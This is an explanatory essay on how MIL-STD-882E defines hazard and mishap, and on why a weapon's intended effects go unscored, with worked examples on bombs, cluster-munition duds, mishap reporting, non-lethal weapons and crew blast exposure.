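# Mishap and intended effect in MIL-STD-882E, and where capable AI systems fall

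## What MIL-STD-882E means by hazard and mishap

System safety is the branch of engineering that looks for ways a system could kill or injure people or damage equipment or the environment, and tries to reduce those dangers within the limits of the mission, schedule and budget. The US Department of Defense has had a standard for this work, MIL-STD-882, since 1969. The fifth revision, MIL-STD-882E, dates from May 2012 and covers hardware and software from first design to disposal. Many of the systems it covers are weapons designed to kill and destroy, but an engineer who follows the standard gives no risk score to the destruction of a target, because of how the department defines "hazard" and "mishap". Those definitions are awkward to apply to AI systems, some of which do harm while performing well.

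The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the text of revision E, is open to every military department and defence agency, and it binds a contractor once a solicitation or contract calls for it. If the contract names no tasks, only the definitions and the general requirements are mandatory. Everything else, from a preliminary hazard list to an environmental hazard analysis, is an optional task that the government has to order by number. The Air Force Safety Center's *System safety from a discipline perspective* describes safety professionals working with operators, engineers and developers from the start of an acquisition and looking for hazards throughout the system's life.

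The process has eight elements. The programme manager and the contractor first write down how they will manage hazards. They then identify the hazards, considering hardware, software, human interfaces, the intended use and the operating environment, and enter each one in a hazard tracking system. They assess the risk of each hazard, list possible ways to mitigate it, carry out the ones they choose, and check that they work. An official with the right authority must accept any remaining risk before the programme exposes anyone or anything to it. Finally, the programme office monitors the hazards while the system is in service, and seeks a new acceptance if a risk turns out to be higher than it had thought.

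### Six definitions

The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard as an actual or possible condition that could bring about an "unplanned event or series of events" with harmful results. The harms it lists are death, injury, illness caused by work, the damage or loss of equipment or property, and environmental damage. It calls the unplanned event or series of events a mishap.

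The standard's separate entry for mishap uses different wording, defining it as "an event or series of events resulting in unintentional death, injury" and the other harms on the same list. A second sentence makes an express exception to include negative environmental impacts from planned events.

Risk combines the severity of a mishap, meaning the size of its potential consequences, with its probability. Safety is "freedom from conditions that can cause" any of the listed harms.

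The entries for hazard and mishap apply different tests. A condition is a hazard only if the event it could lead to is unplanned, while an event is a mishap only if the harm is unintentional. The entry for safety has neither requirement, so on its wording a depot full of sound, properly stored warheads is not safe, because a warhead is a condition that can cause death. This has little practical effect, since the department defines system safety, the activity, as the pursuit of acceptable risk, and defines risk in terms of mishaps.

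Most accidents happen during a planned activity, such as a flight, a refuelling or a test firing. If the whole activity counted as the "event", hardly anything would be a hazard, so the event has to be the specific occurrence that causes harm, such as a barrel bursting during the firing. How narrowly an analyst defines the event can therefore decide whether a condition counts as a hazard, and the standard has no rule for this.

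### Severity, probability and the risk assessment code

Analysts express risk as a risk assessment code (RAC), which combines a severity number and a probability letter. A mishap needs to meet only one of a severity category's criteria to fall into that category.

| Severity | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
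| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

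MIL-STD-882E defines its mandatory probability levels mostly in words. The figures in the last column come from an appendix, where the department gives them as an example.

| Probability | Over the life of one item | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to happen often | 10⁻¹ or more |
| B Probable | Will happen several times | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ |
| C Occasional | Likely to happen at some time | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² |
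| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻³ |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one may assume it will not happen | Under 10⁻⁶ |
| F Eliminated | Cannot happen, because the hazard is gone | None |

A probability figure means little without its denominator, which might be the life of one item, a flight hour or a single missile firing. The programme has to document any numerical definition it uses. The Remote level spans a factor of a thousand, while Probable and Occasional each span a factor of ten.

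A matrix then turns each code into one of four risk levels.

| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

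Suppose a bomb rack can release its load while a crew is still fitting it, and the programme expects one fatal drop in 5,000 loadings. A death puts the severity at 1. One in 5,000 is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is probability level D, so the code is 1D and the risk is Serious. The risk level determines who may accept the risk. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the new definitions, listed the authorities: the component acquisition executive for High, the programme executive office for Serious, and the programme manager for Medium and Low. A representative of the future users must also formally concur for High and Serious risks. If a second latch brings the rate below one in a million, the code becomes 1E and the risk Medium. The risk of a potentially fatal mishap cannot be rated lower than Medium unless the hazard is eliminated.

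The latch belongs to a fixed order of precedence for mitigation, which runs from the most effective kind of measure to the least:

1. Choose a design or material that eliminates the hazard.
2. Alter the design to make the mishap less severe or less probable.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as an interlock that interrupts the sequence.
4. Add warning devices.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

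For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid using the last of these alone.

MIL-STD-882E treats software separately because the Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function difficult to determine and impossible to base on historical data. Analysts instead pair severity with the software's degree of control over hardware, rated on a five-step scale from "autonomous" to "no safety impact". This pairing determines how much analysis and testing the code must undergo, but it does not measure risk. Severity still refers to the severity of a mishap, so the software assessment also excludes anything that does not count as a mishap.

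### Why a destroyed target has no score

When a crew fires a working missile at an enemy tank and kills the three soldiers inside, the event is not a mishap, because the crew planned it and intended the harm. Severity and probability apply only to mishaps, so the deaths have no severity category or probability level. Without these there is no RAC, and therefore no risk level for an official to accept. The deaths could be the most certain result of the whole programme and still have no entry in the hazard tracking system.

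The exemption for a weapon's intended effects is an inference from the definitions. No sentence in Revision E exempts the effects of weapons, and its entry on the disciplines that use the process names weapons, explosives, ordnance and combat systems. A programme that logged the intended effects of its missile would break no express rule.

The inference is still strong. In the foreword, the department commits itself to protecting personnel from accidental death and property from accidental destruction. The foreword to the previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), set a goal of "zero mishaps", which no armed force could adopt if hits on the enemy counted. The risk scores would also make no sense. A missile that killed its target in nine shots out of ten would be scored 1A, the worst code in the matrix, and any gain in accuracy would count as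 added risk. Engineers following the order of precedence would have to start by removing the warhead.

"Unintentional" has to apply to every item in the definition's list, though grammatically it could modify only "death", the word directly after it. On that narrower reading, blowing up a bridge on purpose would be a mishap because it damages property. For the reasons just given, that can hardly be the meaning.

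### Planned or not, intended or not

Since one definition turns on the plan and the other on the intention, there are four combinations.

| | Harm intended | Harm unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| **Event planned** | A missile destroys the tank at which its crew fired it. | A gun fires on schedule in training, and the blast damages the crew's hearing. |
| **Event unplanned** | An intruder sets off a stored shell to kill the guards. | A bomb slips from its rack during loading and crushes a handler. |

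The standard exists for cases like the falling bomb. Nobody planned the fall or wanted the injury, so the faulty rack is a hazard, the fall is a mishap, and all the standard's codes and signatures apply. The tank's destruction was both planned and wanted, so the definitions exclude it.

Damage to the crew's hearing is harder to classify. The injury is unintentional, so the event is a mishap under the mishap entry. But somebody planned the shot, and read literally, the hazard entry excludes a condition that leads only to planned events. Since the process begins with a search for hazards, a literal reader could find a mishap with no corresponding hazard and nowhere to record it. An analyst can avoid this problem by separating the shot, which the programme planned, from the crew's standing where the blast exceeds a safe limit, which nobody planned. Environmental damage doesn't require this distinction,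 because the second sentence of the mishap entry explicitly includes planned events.

The example also depends on whether a harm that people foresee can be "unintentional". An armourer may know that years of firing will leave some gunners with partial hearing loss. In ordinary English the loss is still unintentional, because nobody aims at it. On a stricter view, common in law and moral philosophy, a person who acts in full knowledge of a result can count as having intended it, and the definition would then exclude the best-understood injuries first. The environmental sentence supports the ordinary meaning, because pollution from planned events is often entirely predictable and the department wanted it in the analysis.

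The intruder both planned and intended the explosion, so from his standpoint the case belongs with the destroyed tank. The army that owns the shell did neither, which puts the case with the falling bomb from its standpoint. The example fits its own cell only if the plan is the owner's and the intention is the intruder's. The grid therefore can't be used until we settle whose plan and whose intention count, and revision E does not specify this.

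The owner's standpoint fits the rest of the text best. If the victim's standpoint decided what counts as a mishap, every successful strike would be one, because its victims did not intend it. If the attacker's standpoint decided, the analysis of an ammunition store would leave out sabotage and enemy fire. Yet the Department of Defense's examples of requirements that a programme should identify and document include those for insensitive munitions, which are built to react mildly to fire, bullets and fragments. The owner of a shell treats its reaction to a bullet as something to prevent, even when an enemy fired the bullet intentionally.

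Even so, "the owner" is a large organisation, and its members may intend different things. The designer plans for the missile to hit whatever an operator selects, the commander plans an attack on a particular unit, and the operator means to hit the shape on the screen. When these intentions diverge, an effect that one person intended is a mishap to another, and the definitions include no rule for whose intention takes priority. The same problem arises whenever a maker, an owner and a user have different purposes for one system.

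### How the wording changed

*System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), the Department of Defense's revision A of the standard, defined a mishap as an "unplanned event or series of events" with harmful results, and a hazard as a condition that can result in a mishap. The word "unplanned" has since moved to a different place in the definitions. Revision A gave the example that fuel in an undesired location is a hazard, but the fuel itself is not. By the same reasoning, explosive is a hazard when spilled on the magazine floor but not when inside a warhead. So from early on, the concept of a hazard excluded danger that the designers wanted, in the place where they wanted it.

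Revision C, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), still defined a mishap as an unplanned event, but added environmental damage to the harms and ended the definition with the word "Accident." It defined a hazard as "a condition that is prerequisite to a mishap". Hazard was still defined in terms of mishap, so only an accident could have a hazard as its prerequisite.

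In 2000 the Department of Defense removed that link. Revision D defined a hazard as any real or potential condition that can cause injury, illness or death to personnel, or damage to a system, to property or to the environment, without mentioning mishaps or whether the harm was planned. Of the four wordings, this one comes closest to covering a weapon's intended effect, since a live warhead can damage property. But programmes still did not score that effect, because they assessed "mishap risk" and a mishap was still an unplanned event.

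Revision E restored the link, added "unplanned" to the definition of hazard, and replaced "unplanned" with "unintentional" in the definition of mishap. The working group behind the revision regarded both definitions as critical to reaching consensus. Rodriguez, of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, reported that the group added "unplanned" to the definition of hazard to emphasise that "typically mishaps are not planned events". The environmental sentence was meant to let environmental specialists use the same method of risk assessment. Her slides don't explain the choice of "unintentional", but a likely reason is that the definition could no longer require mishaps to be unplanned once some planned events counted as mishaps.

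"Typically" suits what happened, because the drafters were stating a general tendency, though the result reads like a condition. The change also had an effect that the slides do not mention. On the wording, a planned shot that deafened its crew is a mishap under revision E but was not under revisions A, C and D. It is doubtful that this changed much in practice, because every edition since 1977 has listed occupational illness among the harms, and such illness often builds up over years of routine, planned work. A briefing hosted by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) gives the first aim of the rewrite as "evolutionary, not revolutionary", which is further evidence against a deliberate change of scope.

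The group also shortened "mishap risk" to "risk." Rodriguez explained the change as a way to match the department's acquisition instruction. The shorter term sounds broader, but its definition still refers to mishaps.

### A wider mishap for space systems

Programmes can adapt the standard by contract. The Air Force Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019) governed contracts for satellites, launch vehicles and their ground systems. It left most definitions unchanged but added a sentence or two to a few, including "mishap". Under the expanded definition, a mishap included any unplanned event with a space system that injures people, damages the system, or causes "mission capability loss/delay" or the partial or permanent loss of a mission. For reporting purposes, it also included near misses and close calls. The document made matching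 additions to the definition of severity and to that of safety, which came to include freedom from the loss of systems and their mission capability.

If a satellite reaches orbit six months late but harms nobody and breaks nothing, the delay is not a mishap under the unmodified definition, but it is under the tailored one if an unplanned event caused it. A buyer can therefore extend the list of harms to include a system's failure to do its job. The centre kept the requirement that the event be unplanned, so in 2019, as before, a satellite doing exactly what its owner wanted would not count as a mishap, whatever the purpose.

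### Change 1 and the prospect of a revision F

The department amended revision E once, on 27 September 2023, to add the protection of civilians. A month later, Hales (2023) described the edits in this amendment, Change 1, in the briefing *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The only new definition she named is "civilian harm". The other edits she listed are an addition to the foreword, new acronyms, one more example of a requirement that programmes should document, clearer contractual language and some updated references. She listed no change to the definitions of hazard or mishap. A briefing is weaker evidence than a line-by-line comparison of the two texts, but she would probably have mentioned a change to either definition.

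A larger rewrite has been under discussion for longer. In February 2021 the department decided to set up a joint working group, which could recommend adopting a standard from outside government, cancelling MIL-STD-882E or revising it. According to Hales, the group identified 31 outside candidates, found only one viable enough for a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the current text had 62 gaps and that a series of meetings was being used to rank them. They said that if the working group recommended revision F and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, the Air Force would publish it in increments, with a revision G to follow.

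The 2012 definitions of hazard and mishap remain the working ones because no revision F had appeared by September 2026. That month, the document history in GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996), an entry in an online catalogue of engineering standards, still listed the September 2023 text first. The Department of the Air Force (2026) also still cited MIL-STD-882E on high system safety risk in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026.

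## A bomb that explodes on its target, and one that does not

An air-dropped bomb must go years without exploding in a depot, on a trailer or under a wing, and must then explode within a fraction of a second of reaching the place where its crew aimed it. A bomb that goes off early can kill the people carrying it, and one that fails to go off can kill whoever finds it later. MIL-STD-882E treats both failures as hazards. Its definitions exclude the explosion on the target, even though that is far more likely than either failure.

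### From the depot to the field

The Department of Defense requires programmes to assess each hazard in every "mode" of a system, such as storage, transport, maintenance, test and operation. An analyst therefore considers the explosions that might happen, or fail to happen, at each stage of the bomb's life. The table shows this analysis for a high-explosive bomb with an impact fuze, which sets off the main charge when the bomb hits something.

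| Stage | Event | In the hazard log? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A depot fire heats the bomb until it explodes. | Yes | Nobody planned the explosion or wanted the harm. |
| Carriage | Radio energy from a ship's radar sets off the bomb under the wing. | Yes | As above. |
| Carriage | The bomb sticks on its rack and drops off when the aircraft lands. | Yes | The crew planned to drop it, but not there. |
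| Release | In an emergency the crew drops the bomb unarmed into the sea, and it stays silent. | No, apart from any pollution | The crew planned the drop and wanted no explosion. |
| Release | The bomb explodes two seconds after leaving the aircraft. | Yes | The crew planned an explosion, but not then. |
| Impact | The bomb explodes on its target. | No | The crew planned the event and intended the harm. |
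| Impact | The bomb hits its target and stays silent. | Yes | It could still explode when somebody disturbs it. |
| Aftermath | A farmer's plough sets off the bomb. | Yes | This is the mishap that the silent bomb could lead to. |
| Aftermath | A disposal team blows up the bomb with a charge of its own. | No, unless it hurts somebody | The team planned the explosion. |

A bomb's failure to explode goes into the log because it may lead to harm later. The wasted flight and the surviving target are mission losses, which the standard does not list as harms unless a buyer adds them, as the Air Force did for satellites.

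A bomb's outward state also doesn't show whether its explosion would be a mishap or an intended effect. A bomb with a long-delay fuze, set to explode six hours after impact, can look exactly like a dud until then. Its explosion is an intended effect if it harms the people the crew meant to harm.

### Scoring a premature detonation

The figures here are invented, but the probability levels are the standard's example values. Suppose one bomb in 10,000 explodes just after release, close enough to destroy the aircraft and kill the crew. At 10⁻⁴ per release, the code is 1D and the risk is Serious.

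The programme now adds a second lock, which fails once in 200 releases, to the arming mechanism. If the two locks fail independently, the probability of an early explosion becomes 1/10,000 × 1/200, or 5 in 10 million. That makes the code 1E and the risk Medium. Over a stock of 20,000 bombs, the expected number of early explosions falls from 2 to 0.01, and the chance of at least one from about 86 per cent to about 1 per cent.

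The multiplication is valid only if the locks fail independently. If a bad batch of batteries could disable both, the true rate might be much closer to the original 1 in 10,000. Test drops would not reveal the error, because the programme would need about six million releases without an early explosion to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 5 in 10 million. The programme therefore has to rely on component data and an argument about how the parts can fail together.

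### Scoring the explosion on the target

Suppose the same bomb explodes as designed in 95 of every 100 drops, and each such explosion can kill. At a probability of 0.95, the code is 1A and the risk is High, two levels above the risk with the improved arming mechanism.

If the bomb's explosion on its target counted as a mishap, the standard's first choice of mitigation would be to eliminate the hazard. That would mean filling the case with concrete instead of explosive, and the programme would no longer have a weapon. The lower-priority measures would also work against the bomb's purpose. They could mean shrinking the charge, making the fuze less reliable, warning the people underneath or giving them protective equipment. Even with an unreliable fuze, the risk rating would stay High until the bomb worked less than once in 1,000 drops, and would reach Medium only below once in a million.

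This usual argument for leaving out the designed effect is weaker than it seems, because the process would still allow the bomb if its designed explosion were counted as a hazard. The Department of Defense wants hazards eliminated "if possible", and otherwise wants the risk reduced to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance. A programme manager could log the explosion as 1A, record that every mitigation would ruin the bomb's performance, and submit the entry for approval.

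But the entry would be close to useless, because every working bomb would have the same one, and a bomb that rarely worked would get a lower risk rating. Senior officials would routinely sign off on a High risk for each new weapon, which could make them less attentive to a High risk that needs fixing.

Wanted and unwanted effects also conflict. If engineers raise the fuze's reliability from 90 to 99 per cent, duds become ten times rarer and explosions on the target become a tenth more common. If both counted as risk, an analyst adding up expected deaths would probably prefer the worse fuze, because deaths on the target would far outnumber those from duds. The scale works only if everybody involved wants less of whatever it measures, and the bomb's owner wants fewer duds but not fewer hits.

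So the designed effect doesn't belong on this scale. Excluding it has a real drawback, though, because it may still need to be tracked. A logged hazard has an official who accepted its risk and, if the contract includes the standard's optional Task 101, named people acting on it. The designed explosion has no accepted risk level, no responsible person in the log and nothing that would prompt a reassessment. If a warhead throws lethal fragments 50% farther than the requirement specified, the safety process has no entry to correct unless someone first identifies an unintended harm.

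A defender of the standard can answer that other people are responsible for the weapon's intended effect. Users write the performance requirement, lawyers review the weapon, and a commander orders the strike. The Department of Defense's *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012) describes the purpose of legal reviews as keeping the weapons the department buys consistent with treaties, customary international law and the law of war. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody examines what a bomb does, but a weaker one to the complaint that nobody keeps track of the harm. Lawyers decide whether a weapon is lawful and commanders decide whether to attack a target, and neither task requires a running estimate of the harm for which a named official is responsible. The gap is most serious for civilians near the target, and the department partly addressed their case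 in its 2023 amendment.

### Duds and cluster munitions

A dud fails to cause the harm its owner wanted and may later injure someone by accident. The standard defines a safety-critical function as one "whose failure to operate or incorrect operation will directly result in" a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The arming lock clearly qualifies. The detonation of the main charge is harder to classify. A dud hurts nobody until something disturbs it, such as a plough or a child's hand, so an analyst could reasonably say that the failure to detonate does not "directly" result in the injury.

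The dud is a hazard either way, because it could lead to a mishap. The department also tells programmes to consider effects on the public. Its optional Task 403 has the contractor supply disposal teams with design data, recommended procedures for making the weapon safe, and items for tests and training, so the department evidently does not expect every bomb to work.

Cluster munitions leave a very large number of duds. These weapons open in the air and scatter a few dozen to hundreds of small bombs, called submunitions or bomblets. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) reported that some manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent, while mine clearance specialists frequently reported 10 to 30 per cent. Conditions that factory figures do not capture may explain part of the gap. Bomblets fail more often when they are old, land in mud, catch in trees, suffer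 damage after they disperse or strike the ground at an angle that does not trigger the fuze.

US and British forces used 1.8 to 2 million bomblets in the first three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They would have left 36,000 to 40,000 duds at a failure rate of 2 per cent, and 540,000 to 600,000 at 30 per cent.

Laos gives a rough idea of how often a dud hurts somebody. The Congressional Research Service cites a Red Cross estimate of 9 to 27 million unexploded submunitions left there after the wars of the 1960s and 1970s, and more than 10,000 civilian casualties since. That is about one casualty for every 900 to 2,700 duds. The rate elsewhere will depend on how many people live and farm nearby and how quickly anyone clears the ground, but one in 1,000 is a fair illustrative figure.

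Take a canister that holds 200 bomblets and apply the standard's example levels, with severity 1 because a dud can kill.

| Failure rate | Duds per canister | Casualties per canister | Code per canister | Casualties per bomblet | Code per bomblet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 20 | 0.02 | 1B (High) | 10⁻⁴ | 1D (Serious) |
| 1 per cent | 2 | 0.002 | 1C (High) | 10⁻⁵ | 1D (Serious) |

The same weapon is a High risk if the analyst counts canisters and a Serious risk if the analyst counts bomblets. A tenfold improvement in the fuze should spare nine out of ten victims, but the matrix is so coarse that the risk level stays the same with either method of counting.

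### The 1 per cent rule

In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy under which, after 2018, US forces could use only cluster munitions that left no more than about 1 per cent of their submunitions as unexploded duds. No commander could waive this limit. The Department of Defense's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008) called it a safety standard and described the harm from duds as "unintended consequences", which matches how system safety treats a mishap. The policy also required the military to remove all but a tiny fraction of its cluster munitions from the active stockpile by the end of 2018, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017).

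The department dropped the deadline 13 months before it was due to take effect. In a memorandum of 30 November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan kept the existing stock in service until better weapons could replace it, without setting a date. In extreme situations, combatant commanders, the officers in charge of US forces in a region or function, may approve the use of weapons that do not meet the 1 per cent standard. Shanahan argued that area weapons were necessary against enemies who were massed or whose location was not precisely known, and that they might cause less collateral damage than single large warheads.

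The limit still applies in part to new purchases. The department may buy cluster munitions that meet the 2008 standard, or that have advanced features to reduce the danger from duds. According to The War Zone's *Here’s What You Need to Know About the US Military’s New Cluster*, a weapon with a dud rate above 1 per cent is acceptable if its bomblets disarm or destroy themselves within 15 minutes.

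Self-destruction is an awkward case under the standard's definitions. The designers plan the late explosion to protect people. If it injures a medic who has reached the spot after ten minutes, the event was planned but the injury was unintentional, so it is a mishap under the 2012 wording. The feature therefore removes one hazard but introduces a smaller one, which belongs in the log.

In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) still described the 2017 memorandum as the most recent US policy. The United States last used cluster munitions in Yemen in 2009, but it has kept its stockpiles and began sending some to Ukraine in 2023. In February 2026, reports emerged of a contract worth at least $210 million with an Israeli state-owned manufacturer. Common Dreams' *Warning of 'Lasting Risk to Civilians,' Groups Urge Congress to Block Purchase*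 says the purchase includes a new artillery shell, the XM1208, designed to have a failure rate below 1 per cent. It also reports researchers' doubts that such test results hold in the field, which are reasonable given the record of manufacturers' figures. In September, Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) added that the United States had disclosed a plan to send more to Ukraine.

Even a fuze that never failed would prevent only part of the harm from cluster munitions. They killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, and civilians made up 87 per cent of those whose status was recorded. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) divides the total into 946 casualties from attacks and 117 from unexploded remnants. About 11 per cent of the known casualties therefore came from the failures a dud limit is meant to prevent.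 That share understates the problem in one respect, because remnants go on injuring people long after the attacks stop. Iraq, where the contamination dates mainly from 1991 and 2003, recorded four casualties in 2025.

### What the mishap reports leave out

System safety concerns possible future mishaps. The US military's procedure for counting mishaps that have already happened has a similar exclusion. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), usually cited as DoDI 6055.07, includes a flow chart with two questions. The first is whether an event caused death, injury, illness or property damage. If it did, the second is "Was the outcome of the event intended?" If the answer is yes, no mishap occurred. The glossary instead defines a mishap as an "unplanned event" or series of events. Semper Admin's *DODI 6055.07*, a reference page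 for Marines, still listed the 2011 instruction in May 2026.

After an event passes the flow chart, the reporting officer checks it against 21 exemptions. The rules give these results for the bomb and the people around it.

| Event | Reportable under the instruction? |
|---|---|
| Enemy fire destroys the aircraft and its bombs. | No |
| Friendly forces shoot down the aircraft by mistake. | Yes |
| A test bomb wrecks an old truck that served as the target. | No |
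| The same test accidentally injures a technician. | Yes |
| A crew deliberately jettisons a sound bomb and causes no injury or damage. | No |
| A saboteur blows up the depot. | No |
| One airman murders another. | No |

The exemption for tests covers "intentional or expected damage" to the department's equipment or property, but not injury. The expected loss of a truck is therefore exempt, but an injury to a technician is not, even if the programme could have predicted it. Suicide and intentionally self-inflicted injury are also exempt, as are most assaults outside official duties. Navy and Marine Corps guidance similarly excludes combat losses, intentionally self-inflicted injuries and injuries to people eluding custody.

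The flow chart is worded in the passive, so it does not specify whose intention counts. MIL-STD-882E has the same gap. The exemptions suggest that the question is about the department's intention. A murderer intends the death, so if anyone's intention could end the inquiry, the flow chart would already exclude murder, and no exemption would be needed. This inference is not conclusive, because the exemptions overlap with the flow chart elsewhere. Intentional damage in a test is also on the list, though the flow chart should already exclude it.

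The design rule and the reporting rule treat sabotage differently. Designers have to consider how a bomb will react to an enemy's bullet, but if such a bullet blows up a depot, the reporting instruction exempts the loss. The difference is defensible because the design rule is meant to make the bomb harder to set off by accident or attack, while the reporting rule is meant to produce accident statistics that officials can use.

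Engineers can lose information when a mishap is mistaken for enemy action. The Department of Defense directs programs to use mishap data when they look for hazards, and program offices must contribute a hazard analysis to the investigation of serious system-related mishaps. Losses from enemy action are excluded from both. If a faulty fuze makes a bomb explode early over hostile territory, the loss fits the definition of a mishap. But investigators without the wreckage may attribute it to enemy fire, and the fault then never appears in the mishap data.

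Even when a mishap is exempt, separate federal record-keeping rules still apply if it involves injury or illness to the department's own personnel on duty. A farmer killed by an old dud fits the instruction's definition of a mishap, which covers injury to outsiders from the department's activities, and none of the exemptions plainly covers his death. But a unit seems very unlikely to file a report on it thirty years later.

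### A limit on injury to the target

The Department of Defense does set a limit on how one class of weapon, non-lethal weapons, should affect its targets. These weapons are meant to stop or repel people with relatively reversible effects. The department develops them to minimise the probability of death and of significant or permanent injury, but does not promise to eliminate that risk. Its 2012 instruction on their human effects, DoDI 3200.19, expressly covers effects on targets and leaves operators to other procedures.

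The measure is the risk of significant injury (RSI), the likelihood that the weapon directly causes death, permanent injury or an injury that needs more than basic first aid. The instruction grades injuries by the care they require. Index 0 is care that the injured person or a companion can give, index 1 is emergency care such as resuscitation, and index 2 is hospital treatment or surgery. An injury is significant if it is index 1 or higher. Grading by care suits a target better than the severity table in MIL-STD-882E, which grades lesser injuries by lost work days.

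The organisation that writes the requirement for each weapon sets an acceptable RSI, with advice from the forces that will use it, so the permitted figure can differ between weapons. The requirement must include both the RSI and the weapon's effectiveness as key attributes or key performance parameters. A review board with medical and safety members from each service examines the evidence on human effects before the main acquisition decisions. Commanders receive the RSI so that they know the danger before they use the weapon. The effect on the target therefore has a number and people responsible for it, while the safety process assigns neither to the bomb's designed explosion.

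The limit forces a trade-off that designers of a lethal bomb do not face. *Risk of Significant Injury Parameters for Non-Lethal Weapons Solutions*, from the Pentagon-sponsored information centre DSIAC, describes the developer's task as finding the dose that achieves the desired effect while keeping injury within acceptable bounds. The Active Denial System, for example, heats the skin with a beam of millimetre waves until people move away. The beam must deliver enough energy to make them move without burning them.

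Suppose, using invented figures, that a beam drives back 95 people in 100 at one setting and significantly injures one in 2,000. At a higher setting, it drives back 99 in 100 and significantly injures one in 200. If the acceptable risk of significant injury (RSI) is one in 1,000, the higher setting fails the requirement even though it drives back more people. The developer can apply such a limit because the beam is intended to make people retreat, not to burn them seriously. A high-explosive bomb is usually intended to kill or seriously injure the people it is aimed at, so such a limit could protect only the people around them.

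## Crew injuries and pollution from planned firing

A howitzer can fire as planned, hit its target and work without fault, yet still injure its crew and contaminate the ground in front of it. The definitions of hazard and mishap conflict on cases like this, where the event is planned but the harm is unintended. The Department of Defense (DoD) addressed crew injuries by writing an optional analysis with its own definition of a health hazard, and addressed pollution by adding a sentence to the definition of mishap.

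### How a weapon injures the people who fire it

Blast overpressure is a sudden rise in air pressure above the normal level, which spreads as a wave from an explosion or a gun being fired. In a howitzer, hot gas from the burning propellant drives the shell up the barrel and bursts from the muzzle behind it. Many howitzers have a muzzle brake, a slotted fitting that reduces recoil by turning some of the gas sideways and backwards, but this also sends a stronger wave towards the crew. Some shoulder-fired weapons avoid recoil by venting gas from the rear, so the gunner's head is next to a tube open at both ends. Walls and hard ground can reflect the wave back at the crew.

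Health.mil's *Blast Overpressure Provider Support Tool* (2025), a fact sheet for clinicians, separates high-level from low-level blast. High-level blast comes from incoming munitions such as roadside bombs, mainly in combat, and can immediately cause amputation, brain injury or hearing damage. A crew's own weapon usually produces low-level blast. The fact sheet lists symptoms including headaches, dizziness, ringing in the ears, poor sleep, irritability, memory problems and slower thinking and reactions.

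Evidence that low-level blast causes lasting harm is suggestive but not conclusive. DoD's *Interim Safety Guidance For Managing Brain Health Risk From Blast Overpressure* (2021) cites "some evidence" that repeated exposure may harm brain health (Belanger, Bowling and Yao 2020; Belding et al. 2021). It also states that some military jobs carry a higher risk of exposure throughout a career.

Soldiers have headaches and bad sleep for many reasons, and a gunner with ten years' service may also have been in a vehicle crash or near an enemy bomb. Researchers can't easily separate the effects of firing from these other causes without a record of how much blast each person received. DoD's *BOP Data Collection Protocol* (2024) provides for personal exposure monitoring, in which service members wear gauges that record blast pressure.

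The department's 2021 medical guidance defined occupational blast overpressure as exposure "resulting from the intended use of weapon systems" in training or combat. It therefore covers planned firing, which MIL-STD-882E's definition of hazard excludes if read literally.

### Pressure limits and stand-off distances

In an August 2024 memorandum, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks used a peak pressure of 4 pounds per square inch (psi), about 28 kilopascals, as the threshold for managing blast exposure. Three months earlier, in the first edition of a guide to the blast from particular weapons, the department had recommended stand-off distances for instructors and range safety officers, and for assistant gunners, spotters and loaders who have some choice about where they stand (DoD, 2024).

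In open air, a blast wave loses roughly half its peak pressure or more each time the distance doubles, so an instructor who receives 8 psi two metres from the muzzle should receive about 4 psi or less at four metres. The gunner can't step away from a weapon that rests on his shoulder, so protecting him takes a different design, better protective equipment or fewer rounds.

A peak limit also treats each shot separately. A loader who receives 3.5 psi from each of 60 rounds in a day never exceeds the 4 psi limit but may be at more risk than someone who receives 5 psi once. The 2024 guide partly covers this case with the principle that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which also applies below the limit.

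The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War (DoW), published an expanded second edition of the guide in July (DoW, 2026). It covers contour maps as well as stand-off distances. A contour map can show an instructor that one side of a gun is safer than the other at the same distance. The department promises to add more weapons, types of ammunition and firing conditions as testing continues.

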